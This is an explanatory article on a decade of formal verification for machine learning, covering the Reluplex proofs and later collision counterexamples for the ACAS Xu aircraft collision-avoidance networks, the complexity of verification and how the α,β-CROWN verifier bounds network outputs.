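# What a decade of formal verification for machine learning delivered

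## What was promised in 2016, and what a proof about a neural network says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system does what its designers require. An engineer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the system meets the specification, or to find an input for which it doesn't. Computer scientists developed the method for circuits and programs that people design line by line. Since about 2016, a growing field has tried to extend it to machine learning, where nobody writes the rules down and a training algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers to fit examples.

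### Proofs about chips and ordinary software

Intel has concentrated on proving its arithmetic circuits correct since 1994, when customers learned that its Pentium processor divided certain numbers wrongly (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021). *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest account of this work. It describes how Intel dropped coverage-driven testing (random inputs steered towards interesting cases) for the part of the chip that carries out its computations, and relied mainly on proof instead. That part implements more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions. The work took about twenty person-years, with a team perhaps slightly larger than a testing team would have been. The argument for proof was that a single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, of which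 testing can cover only a negligible fraction.

Three bugs still reached the silicon, the fewest for any part of the chip. None of them contradicted a proof. One escaped because the specification omitted the condition that went wrong. Another was in logic that the team had not yet verified when the design went to the factory. The third was an error in the protocol for working with the memory unit, which the circuit followed correctly. Intel evidently still thought the method worthwhile. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive verification of this component has been standard in virtually all Core projects for two decades.

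Formal verification has also succeeded in software. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty verified systems in real use. They include 158,000 lines of code for the Roissy airport shuttle; seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 31 person-years for a little over 10,000 lines; and CompCert, a compiler proved to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. It also cites engineers who found a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed.

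Huang and colleagues stress that each of these results shows only that a particular program meets a particular specification under particular assumptions, and any of these can be wrong. To catch faulty assumptions, Intel turned those in its proofs into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the whole chip, and the team corrected many of the assumptions as a result.

Learned systems seemed to need verification even more urgently. By 2016 researchers knew that image classifiers with excellent test scores would change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice, and there was no source code to check for the mistake. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointed to seL4 as evidence that verification had matured, and argued that it should be possible to verify the designs of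 AI systems too. They also identified the main obstacle, which is that ordinary software is proved correct against a fixed, known model of a computer, while a robot works in surroundings its designer only partly knows.

### The 2016 agenda

In July 2016 Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, of the University of California, Berkeley, turned this hope into a research programme in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the standard problem in formal methods, which Seshia (2021) summarises in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* as whether a system S, running in an environment E, satisfies a specification φ. A verifier should return yes, ideally with a proof, or no, with a counterexample. Engineers can write down S, E and φ for a chip, but Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argued that machine learning complicates all three, and they named five challenges.

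**Modelling the environment.** A proof covers only the environment in the model. The usual cautious approach is to let the environment do anything within broad limits, but a traffic model in which other drivers can do anything will always allow a crash, so the verifier reports endless failures that are useless to the engineer. Often the designer does not know how many other cars and people will be present. The 2016 paper proposed starting from the system, deriving the weakest assumptions about the environment that would keep it safe, and monitoring those assumptions while the system runs.

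Nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, so it is hard to write a formal specification for a system that detects them. Machine learning uses labelled examples as the specification instead, but those cover a finite set of inputs, and a proof needs a statement about all possible inputs. "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" suggested specifying the whole system first, for example by requiring that the car keep a minimum distance from any object, and deriving from that what the vision component has to get right.

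**Modelling a system that learns.** A later version of the paper gave the scale of the problem. A colour camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, and the networks being used had up to 60 million parameters. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a proof about an earlier version of the network may not hold for the current one.

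Training and test data largely determine what a learned system does, so the 2016 paper proposed using formal methods to help generate realistic, varied examples that obey stated constraints.

**Scaling up the verifiers.** Hardware verification depended on fast general-purpose solvers for logical problems. A self-driving car involves discrete decisions, continuous motion and unpredictable people, and no algorithm can decide every question about systems like this.

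By 2021 Seshia had merged the list's data and scale challenges into one and added another, design for correctness. This means building a system in a way that guarantees it is correct, with run-time safeguards for whatever the proof does not cover.

The goal also became less strict. The 2016 abstract defined verified AI as systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematical requirements, while the 2020 abstract called for "strong, ideally provable" assurances. This is a retreat, though a sensible one, because it allows evidence that falls short of proof. Seshia's own 2021 showcase relied on such evidence. His team ran 1,294 simulations of a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crossed, found that 2% violated the safety specification, and tried seven selected cases on a test track. Cases that were safe in simulation were safe on the track 93.5% of the time, and unsafe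 ones were unsafe 62.5% of the time. This kind of testing is useful for finding failures, but it doesn't establish whether all of them were found.

### The verification question

A trained neural network is a mathematical function, and a less mysterious one than its reputation suggests. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function. The commonest choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and constants. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs, four ReLU neurons and two outputs:

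- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)
- y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, so the outputs are 4 and −9.

Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, the verification question for a network f is whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) is outside Y.

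Suppose the specification is that y₁ must be at least y₂ for every input. We can prove this for all of the infinitely many inputs without running the network. A ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are at least zero, which makes y₁ at least zero and y₂ at most zero.

Let X be the square in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the specification be that y₁ never exceeds 5. The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 0) all pass, but (1, −1) gives y₁ = 6, so the specification is false. The points that violate it fill less than 2% of the square, and fifty random tests have roughly a 40% chance of missing them all. A patient tester would soon find the violation with two input variables, but could not count on finding one with 1.8 million.

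A verifier can calculate limits instead. On this square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ lie between 0 and 2, which proves that y₁ is at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. The real maximum is 6, so y₁ ≤ 7 is also true, but this calculation doesn't prove it. The calculated limit is too high because it allows z₁ and z₂ to both equal 2, which no single input can produce.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. The calculation above is sound but incomplete, and its result for y₁ ≤ 7 is "unknown". Incompleteness is inconvenient, but an unsound verifier is worse than none because people will rely on its results.

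Completeness takes a lot of computation. One way to achieve it is to split every ReLU into its two cases, returning zero or passing its input through. The whole network is linear within any one combination of cases, so the question is easy to answer there. Four neurons give at most 16 combinations, but 300 give up to 2<sup>300</sup>, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one individually.

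### Local robustness

Most of the field's results concern one specification, local robustness, which requires a network's answer to stay the same for every input within a set distance of a given input. That distance is called the perturbation radius, written ε. If the distance between two images is measured as the largest change to any one pixel, ε is the most that any pixel's value may change. In the terms above, X is the set of all images within ε of the original, and Y is the set of outputs in which the original class keeps the highest score. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition also requires the answer to match the true label. Without that requirement, a network that labels every image a cat would count as robust.

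For each input there is a largest radius at which robustness holds. A proof of robustness at some radius gives a lower bound on this limit. An adversarial example is a counterexample to robustness, so its distance from the input gives an upper bound.

Local robustness is attractive because it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, only an image and its label. But relying on individual images also limits what a proof covers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that there is usually no precise mathematical description of the inputs a network will receive in use, so specifications approximate them with small regions around the examples in a dataset. A new photograph of a different pedestrian in different light will normally lie outside all of these regions, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

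### Four things a proof can be about

Claims to have "verified" an AI system can refer to very different things, and a proof about one does not carry over to another.

Most results treat the network as a mathematical function computed with exact real numbers. Even then, Cordeiro and colleagues point out, verifiers normally work on a copy of the network translated into ONNX, a standard exchange format whose operations have no formally defined meaning.

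A computer runs a program that only approximates that function, using rounded numbers. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate how a program can depart from the mathematics with two almost identical definitions of the factorial, one in the programming language OCaml and one in Haskell. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell version returns the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml version returns 458793068007522304 because OCaml's standard integers have a fixed size and overflow. Rounding in a neural network is subtler, but it can also mean that a property proved for the ideal function does not hold for the program.

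A property that relates one input of a network to one output is an open-loop property. Whether a car stops in time is a closed-loop property of the whole physical system. It depends on the controller, the brakes and the road over many successive decisions, each of which changes what the camera sees next. In Seshia's track tests, the car's software lost sight of the pedestrian several times, and how much each lapse mattered depended on where the car was at the time. A closed-loop proof therefore needs a model of the physical world, and it applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

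Finally, a proof can be about something an AI produces, such as a program or a piece of mathematics. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, can do this without any information about the network, so the network's size does not matter. The hard part is then specifying what counts as a correct output. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme, later based its plan for powerful AI on checking outputs this way.

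### The first attempts

Work on verifying neural networks began before the Berkeley agenda. The best-known early attempt is probably *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in 2010 by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa. They took a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints, and asked whether the predictions always stay within a safe region. They replaced the network with a coarser version made of linear constraints, built so that if the coarse version is safe, the real one is too. If the coarse version failed on some input, they checked the real network on that input. If the real network failed too, they had a counterexample; otherwise, they refined the approximation and tried again.

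The method was sound and worked on a network with three hidden neurons and 141 training examples. A September 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, explained why this was still a long way from useful. An engineer who wants an output to stay within a range can clamp it to that range. Ordinary geometry gives the arm's position from its joint angles without any learning. It was also unclear what "safe" would mean for a network that sorts images into classes, although the post noted that Pulina and Tacchella had since moved to a property resembling local robustness.

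Size was the harder problem. In tests, general-purpose solvers could handle whole networks of only about 20 hidden neurons, when image classifiers had thousands in a single layer. The first large result came in 2017, from a solver built for ReLUs and applied to a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network.

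## Aircraft collision avoidance: the first networks with useful proofs

The 300-neuron network belongs to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. Large commercial aircraft carry an older system called TCAS. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has several variants, and the Xu variant advises a drone's remote pilot whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply.

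The designers of ACAS Xu worked out this advice in advance. They modelled an encounter as a series of decisions with partly random outcomes, computed a score for each possible advisory in each situation, and stored the scores in a table. The computer on board then only has to look up the current situation and pick the advisory with the lowest score. Seven quantities describe a situation:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
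- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v<sub>own</sub> and v<sub>int</sub>, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).

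### From a table to 45 networks

*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, reports that the table holds scores for 120 million situations. Even after engineers thinned it out, it needed about 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the certified hardware on aircraft. So researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. A single network was slow to run, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLUs, and returns five scores.

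The 45 networks together fit into a few megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they performed as well in simulation as the lookup table and ran about as fast.

The networks were harder to certify than lookup tables. An engineer can check every entry in a table, but a network also gives answers for the points between those entries, and nobody has checked most of those answers. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out a mistake between the points tested.

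### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle these networks. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of its five authors, had also worked on the compression.

Reluplex combines the network, the inputs that the specification covers and the opposite of what the specification requires into one list of constraints. Any set of numbers that satisfies the whole list contains a counterexample, and if no such set exists, the specification holds.

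Without the ReLUs, every constraint would be linear, and a standard method called simplex could solve the problem. Simplex gives each variable a trial value and repairs violations one at a time. When a variable lies outside its allowed range, simplex moves it back and adjusts another variable to keep the equations true. If that pushes the other variable out of its own range, simplex must repair that one too. The process ends when every variable is within its range, or when one is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted within its own range to bring it back.

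Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, extends simplex by giving each neuron two variables, b for the value that enters the ReLU and f for the value that leaves it. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one. The rule f = ReLU(b) is a separate constraint, which Reluplex may violate and repair later.

Their example is a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is the sum of their results. The equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Can an input between 0 and 1 give an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and proceeds as follows:

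| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and f₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The last row satisfies every constraint, so the answer is yes, and x = 0.5 is an example. Reluplex found it without working through the on and off cases of either neuron.

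Repairs don't always converge like this, so once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits that ReLU into its two linear cases and searches each separately.

Splitting all 300 neurons would bring back the 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by calculating limits on the variables as it goes. If the limits show that b must be positive, the neuron is always on and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu tests, splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others. If a variable's lower limit ends up above its upper limit, the current combination of cases is impossible, so Reluplex abandons it and can often undo several earlier splits at once.

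In theory, this method is sound and complete. The program did not quite meet that standard because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions do not guarantee soundness.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

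### What the ten properties required, and which of them held

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that matter to a pilot. These are three of them, with angles in radians:

- φ₁ guards against needless alarms when the intruder is far away and much slower. If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v<sub>own</sub> ≥ 1,145 and v<sub>int</sub> ≤ 60, then the score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.
- φ₃ requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v<sub>own</sub> ≥ 980 and v<sub>int</sub> ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
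- φ₈ requires consistency when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds lie between 600 and 1,200, then either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

Some properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to only one. The times below are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

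| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁: distant, slower intruder; "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | holds for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| φ₂: same situation; "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 8 minutes, 23 hours |
| φ₃: intruder ahead and approaching; turn | holds for 42 | 7.8 hours |
| φ₄: intruder ahead, moving away more slowly; turn | holds for 42 | 3.5 hours |
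| φ₅: intruder near, approaching from the left; "strong right" | holds for 1 | 5.4 hours |
| φ₆: intruder far enough away; "clear of conflict" | holds for 1 | 50 hours |
| φ₇: large vertical separation; no strong turn | no answer for 1 | time ran out |
| φ₈: large vertical separation after "weak left"; stay consistent | fails for 1 | 11 hours |
| φ₉: intruder near after "weak right"; "strong left" | holds for 1 | 28 hours |
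| φ₁₀: intruder far away; "clear of conflict" | holds for 1 | 5.5 hours |

That makes 171 checks, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. The answers took about ten days of computing in total. φ₁ needed about 37,000 splits per network on average, far fewer than 2<sup>300</sup>. Reluplex probably failed to settle φ₇ because the property covers every distance, direction and speed for which the network was designed.

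The counterexample to φ₈ was an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of φ₂ led to no such correction. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable. That judgment may well be right, in which case the counterexamples showed that φ₂ was a poor specification.

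The study also tested local robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks. Reluplex proved one input robust within a perturbation radius of 0.1 in about four hours, and found an adversarial example for another within 0.05. Global robustness, a stronger property, limits how much the scores may change between any two nearby inputs. Checking it requires analysing two copies of the network together, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

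### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Reluplex is designed to avoid splits, but Katz and colleagues also showed that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, so no verifier is likely to be fast on every network.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

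The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D), where each bracket, or clause, has three terms. To prove that verification is at least as hard, we can turn any formula of this kind into a network:

1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Replace "not C" with 1 − c.
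3. Replace each clause with 1 minus ReLU(1 − the sum of its three terms). This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The first clause above becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 only when A and B are false and C is true.
4. Add up the clauses to get the output, and let the specification be that the output never reaches the number of clauses.

A counterexample is then a choice of values that satisfies every clause. Anyone with a fast verifier could use it to solve 3-SAT quickly.

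But a network also accepts fractions as inputs. If every input is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1½, so every clause counts as true and every formula appears satisfiable. The network needs an extra component that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues included one, but Sälzer and Lange (*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, 2021) showed that it allows every value between 0 and 1. They replaced it with z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1, and required every z to be zero.

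Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that verification is in NP. The original argument used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that its numbers can be written in a polynomial number of bits. They instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, only linear constraints remain, and these can be solved quickly. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs that could be either on or off.

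Restricting the shape of the network hardly helps. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with one layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deciding whether the output always stays within a given limit is coNP-complete even with a single input between 0 and 1 and layers only four neurons wide. CoNP-complete is the counterpart of NP-complete for questions where a "no" answer has a short proof.

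These statements are about the worst case, so a verifier may still be fast on many networks that people build. Reluplex's results on ACAS Xu show that a real case can be far easier than the worst case.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Proving a problem NP-complete doesn't establish how slow its best algorithm must be. Researchers often derived such lower bounds from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case.

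In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal version of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, discovered another refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

Many lower bounds relied on the hypothesis and have now lost their support. Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. One is the claim that the obvious method of finding k mutually connected points in a network of n points is essentially the best possible. He adds that such claims may still be true but need another justification.

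Similar claims exist for neural networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concluded that brute-force enumeration is basically the best possible method with respect to the number of inputs. Such claims usually rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a similar unproven assumption, and when they do, better algorithms remain possible.

Verification is still NP-complete, because that result never depended on the hypothesis. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are faster than exponential but still far slower than polynomial, and no one knows whether a polynomial algorithm exists.

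They also don't give us a faster verifier. The construction above translates 3-SAT into verification, but using a better 3-SAT algorithm to verify networks would require translating verification into 3-SAT. Fortnow points out that for several well-known problems, translating into 3-SAT creates so many new variables that the gain disappears, and there is no obvious reason to expect a better result for neural networks. The algorithm isn't practical for 3-SAT either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer's memory.

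### The collisions that remained

All ten properties are open-loop, but keeping aircraft apart, the purpose of ACAS Xu, is a closed-loop property. Katz and colleagues listed as future work a proof that following the advice avoids collisions.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified that the networks steered the aircraft to safety in all ten encounters they studied, including a head-on approach and several in which one aircraft overtook the other. They allowed for some uncertainty in the aircraft's starting position, but the ten encounters cover very little of what can happen in the air.

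Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover the system's full range of speeds, directions and distances. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carries out each advisory exactly and at once. Real conditions are harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would have shown fairly little about real flights, but a collision under them is strong evidence that the system is unsafe.

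Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and one can simply run it on each, however large it is. To keep that number manageable, Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. List every way in which the aircraft can be within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and divide these states into small cells. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 cells.
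2. For each cell and each advisory, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that region, and keep only those for which they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat, second by second. If no earlier states remain, no path leads to that cell. If the path reaches back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the rounded system can collide.

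They then replayed each such path on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart, they made the grid finer and tried again.

Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one encounter, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, which Bak and Tran found particularly concerning, the intruder comes from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path. The networks turn the aircraft back into the path, causing a collision that would not have happened without ACAS Xu.

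Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof, which covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, applies only to the version with rounded inputs. When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original networks at 964.1.

They also ran random simulations under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters included about 17 collisions on average, nearly always between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft were also climbing or descending towards each other, the average was 0.07, so a developer who ran one batch of that size would probably have found no collisions and concluded that there was no problem.

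The study leaves unclear how far the networks caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table they imitate. The first collision looks like a limitation of the design, since Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent it.

### Why the proved properties didn't prevent them

φ₃ sounds like the property that matters most, because it requires a turn when an intruder is dead ahead. Consider the numbers, though. The intruder is at most 1,800 feet away, and the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so the two still pass well within 500 feet of each other. φ₃ holds for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, and it prevents no collision at all in this situation.

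The turn is useful only if it comes much earlier and later turns don't undo it. None of the ten properties requires this. Six of them mainly restrain needless or inconsistent advice, and the other four each require a turn within a narrow range of positions and speeds. The encounter in which the networks turn the aircraft back into danger lasts many seconds, and each piece of advice during it can satisfy all ten properties.

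In another of Bak and Tran's collisions, the networks switch from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the aircraft meet. At that moment the intruder crosses the line directly behind the other aircraft. The physical situation barely changes, but the angle θ, one of the networks' inputs, jumps from −π to π, the opposite end of its range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

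Some open-loop properties do imply safety. The first step is to prove that an aircraft avoids collisions as long as every advisory comes from a permitted set, and the second is to check that the network only gives advisories from that set. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this method to the vertical version of the system. The 2017 properties had no such proof connecting them to collision avoidance.

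### From prototype to benchmark

Katz and colleagues called the networks an early prototype in 2017, and Bak and Tran still did so in 2022. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive verification. None of these studies reports that a neural version entered the published ACAS Xu standard or flew on an aircraft. In the one, modest practical use on record, the counterexample to φ₈ confirmed a fault that the developers meant to correct by retraining.

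Researchers continued to use the networks for much longer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists ACAS Xu among its benchmarks. The networks have probably lasted because they are public and small enough for almost any tool, and because their properties describe something more meaningful than the robustness of a single image. They also make progress easy to measure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the original ten properties in 186 tasks. The competition allows 116 seconds for each task, whereas in 2017 some took days and others never finished.

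## The annual competition: how large a network can be checked

Since 2020 researchers have measured their progress at the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). In 2026 three tools settled all 186 of its ACAS Xu tasks, and none of them works the way Reluplex did. The most successful of the three is α,β-CROWN (pronounced "alpha-beta-CROWN"), from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It won the 2021 competition, the first to rank its entrants, and every one since.

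### Bounding a network with straight lines

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how α,β-CROWN works:

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6. A sketch of the graph shows that this holds, because y is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Nobody can sketch a function of 3,000 inputs, so a verifier has to calculate bounds on the output instead.

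Interval bound propagation takes the least computation. It is the method used to prove y₁ ≤ 8 for Kwiatkowska and Zhang's four-neuron network. Here ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y ≤ 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6 because it assumes the first neuron can be 1 while the second is 0, which no single x allows.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how both neurons depend on x, by enclosing each one between straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Let b be the value that enters a ReLU, and suppose b can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then two things are always true:

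- ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l), which is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph.
- ReLU(b) ≥ αb, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

An upper limit on y needs the upper line for the first neuron, which adds to y, and the lower line for the second, which subtracts from it. The first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½. For the second, ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5). Putting both into the formula for y gives

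y ≤ ½x + ½ − 2α(x − 0.5) = (½ − 2α)x + ½ + α

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it is highest at one end of the range, where it equals |½ − 2α| + ½ + α. A slope of α = 0 makes this 1, no better than intervals, and a slope of α = 1 makes it 3, much worse. The best choice is α = ¼, which removes the term in x and gives a limit of 0.75.

These slopes are the α in the tool's name. A real network has one slope for every neuron that could be either on or off, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them all together in small steps, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the tool can stop adjusting early, though the limit may then be weaker.

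In a network with many layers, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. The tool replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with the appropriate line, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. If each of n inputs can move by up to ε from a starting point x₀, the final limit has the form

y ≤ a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

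where the numbers a₁ to aₙ and c are what remains of the network after all the substitutions. In the example, x₀ is 0, ε is 1, a is ½ − 2α and c is ½ + α. Most of the work consists of multiplying matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly.

This method is less precise because every line leaves a gap between itself and the true ReLU. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the limits get looser from layer to layer because each layer depends on the one before. Tighter limits are possible but usually take much longer to compute.

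### Splitting what the lines cannot settle

In the example, no choice of slope brings the limit below 0.75, so the specification is still unproved. It isn't disproved either, because no x gives a y above 0.5. The tool has to split the problem into cases, and the obvious place to split is x = 0, where the first neuron switches on.

- If x ≤ 0, the first neuron is off. The second receives at most −0.5, so it is off too, and y = 0.
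- If x ≥ 0, the first neuron passes x through unchanged and no longer needs a line. The second still does, which gives y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α. With a slope of ½, this is y ≤ 0.5.

Both limits are below 0.6, which proves the specification. The limit of 0.5 happens to be exact, although the second neuron was never split.

Branch and bound splits the verification problem into cases. For each case, a fast but incomplete method computes a bound on the network's output, while an attack searches for a counterexample. The verifier discards every case whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. Like Reluplex, the method is complete in theory, but each split can double the number of cases. A graphics processor helps because it can bound a large batch of cases at once.

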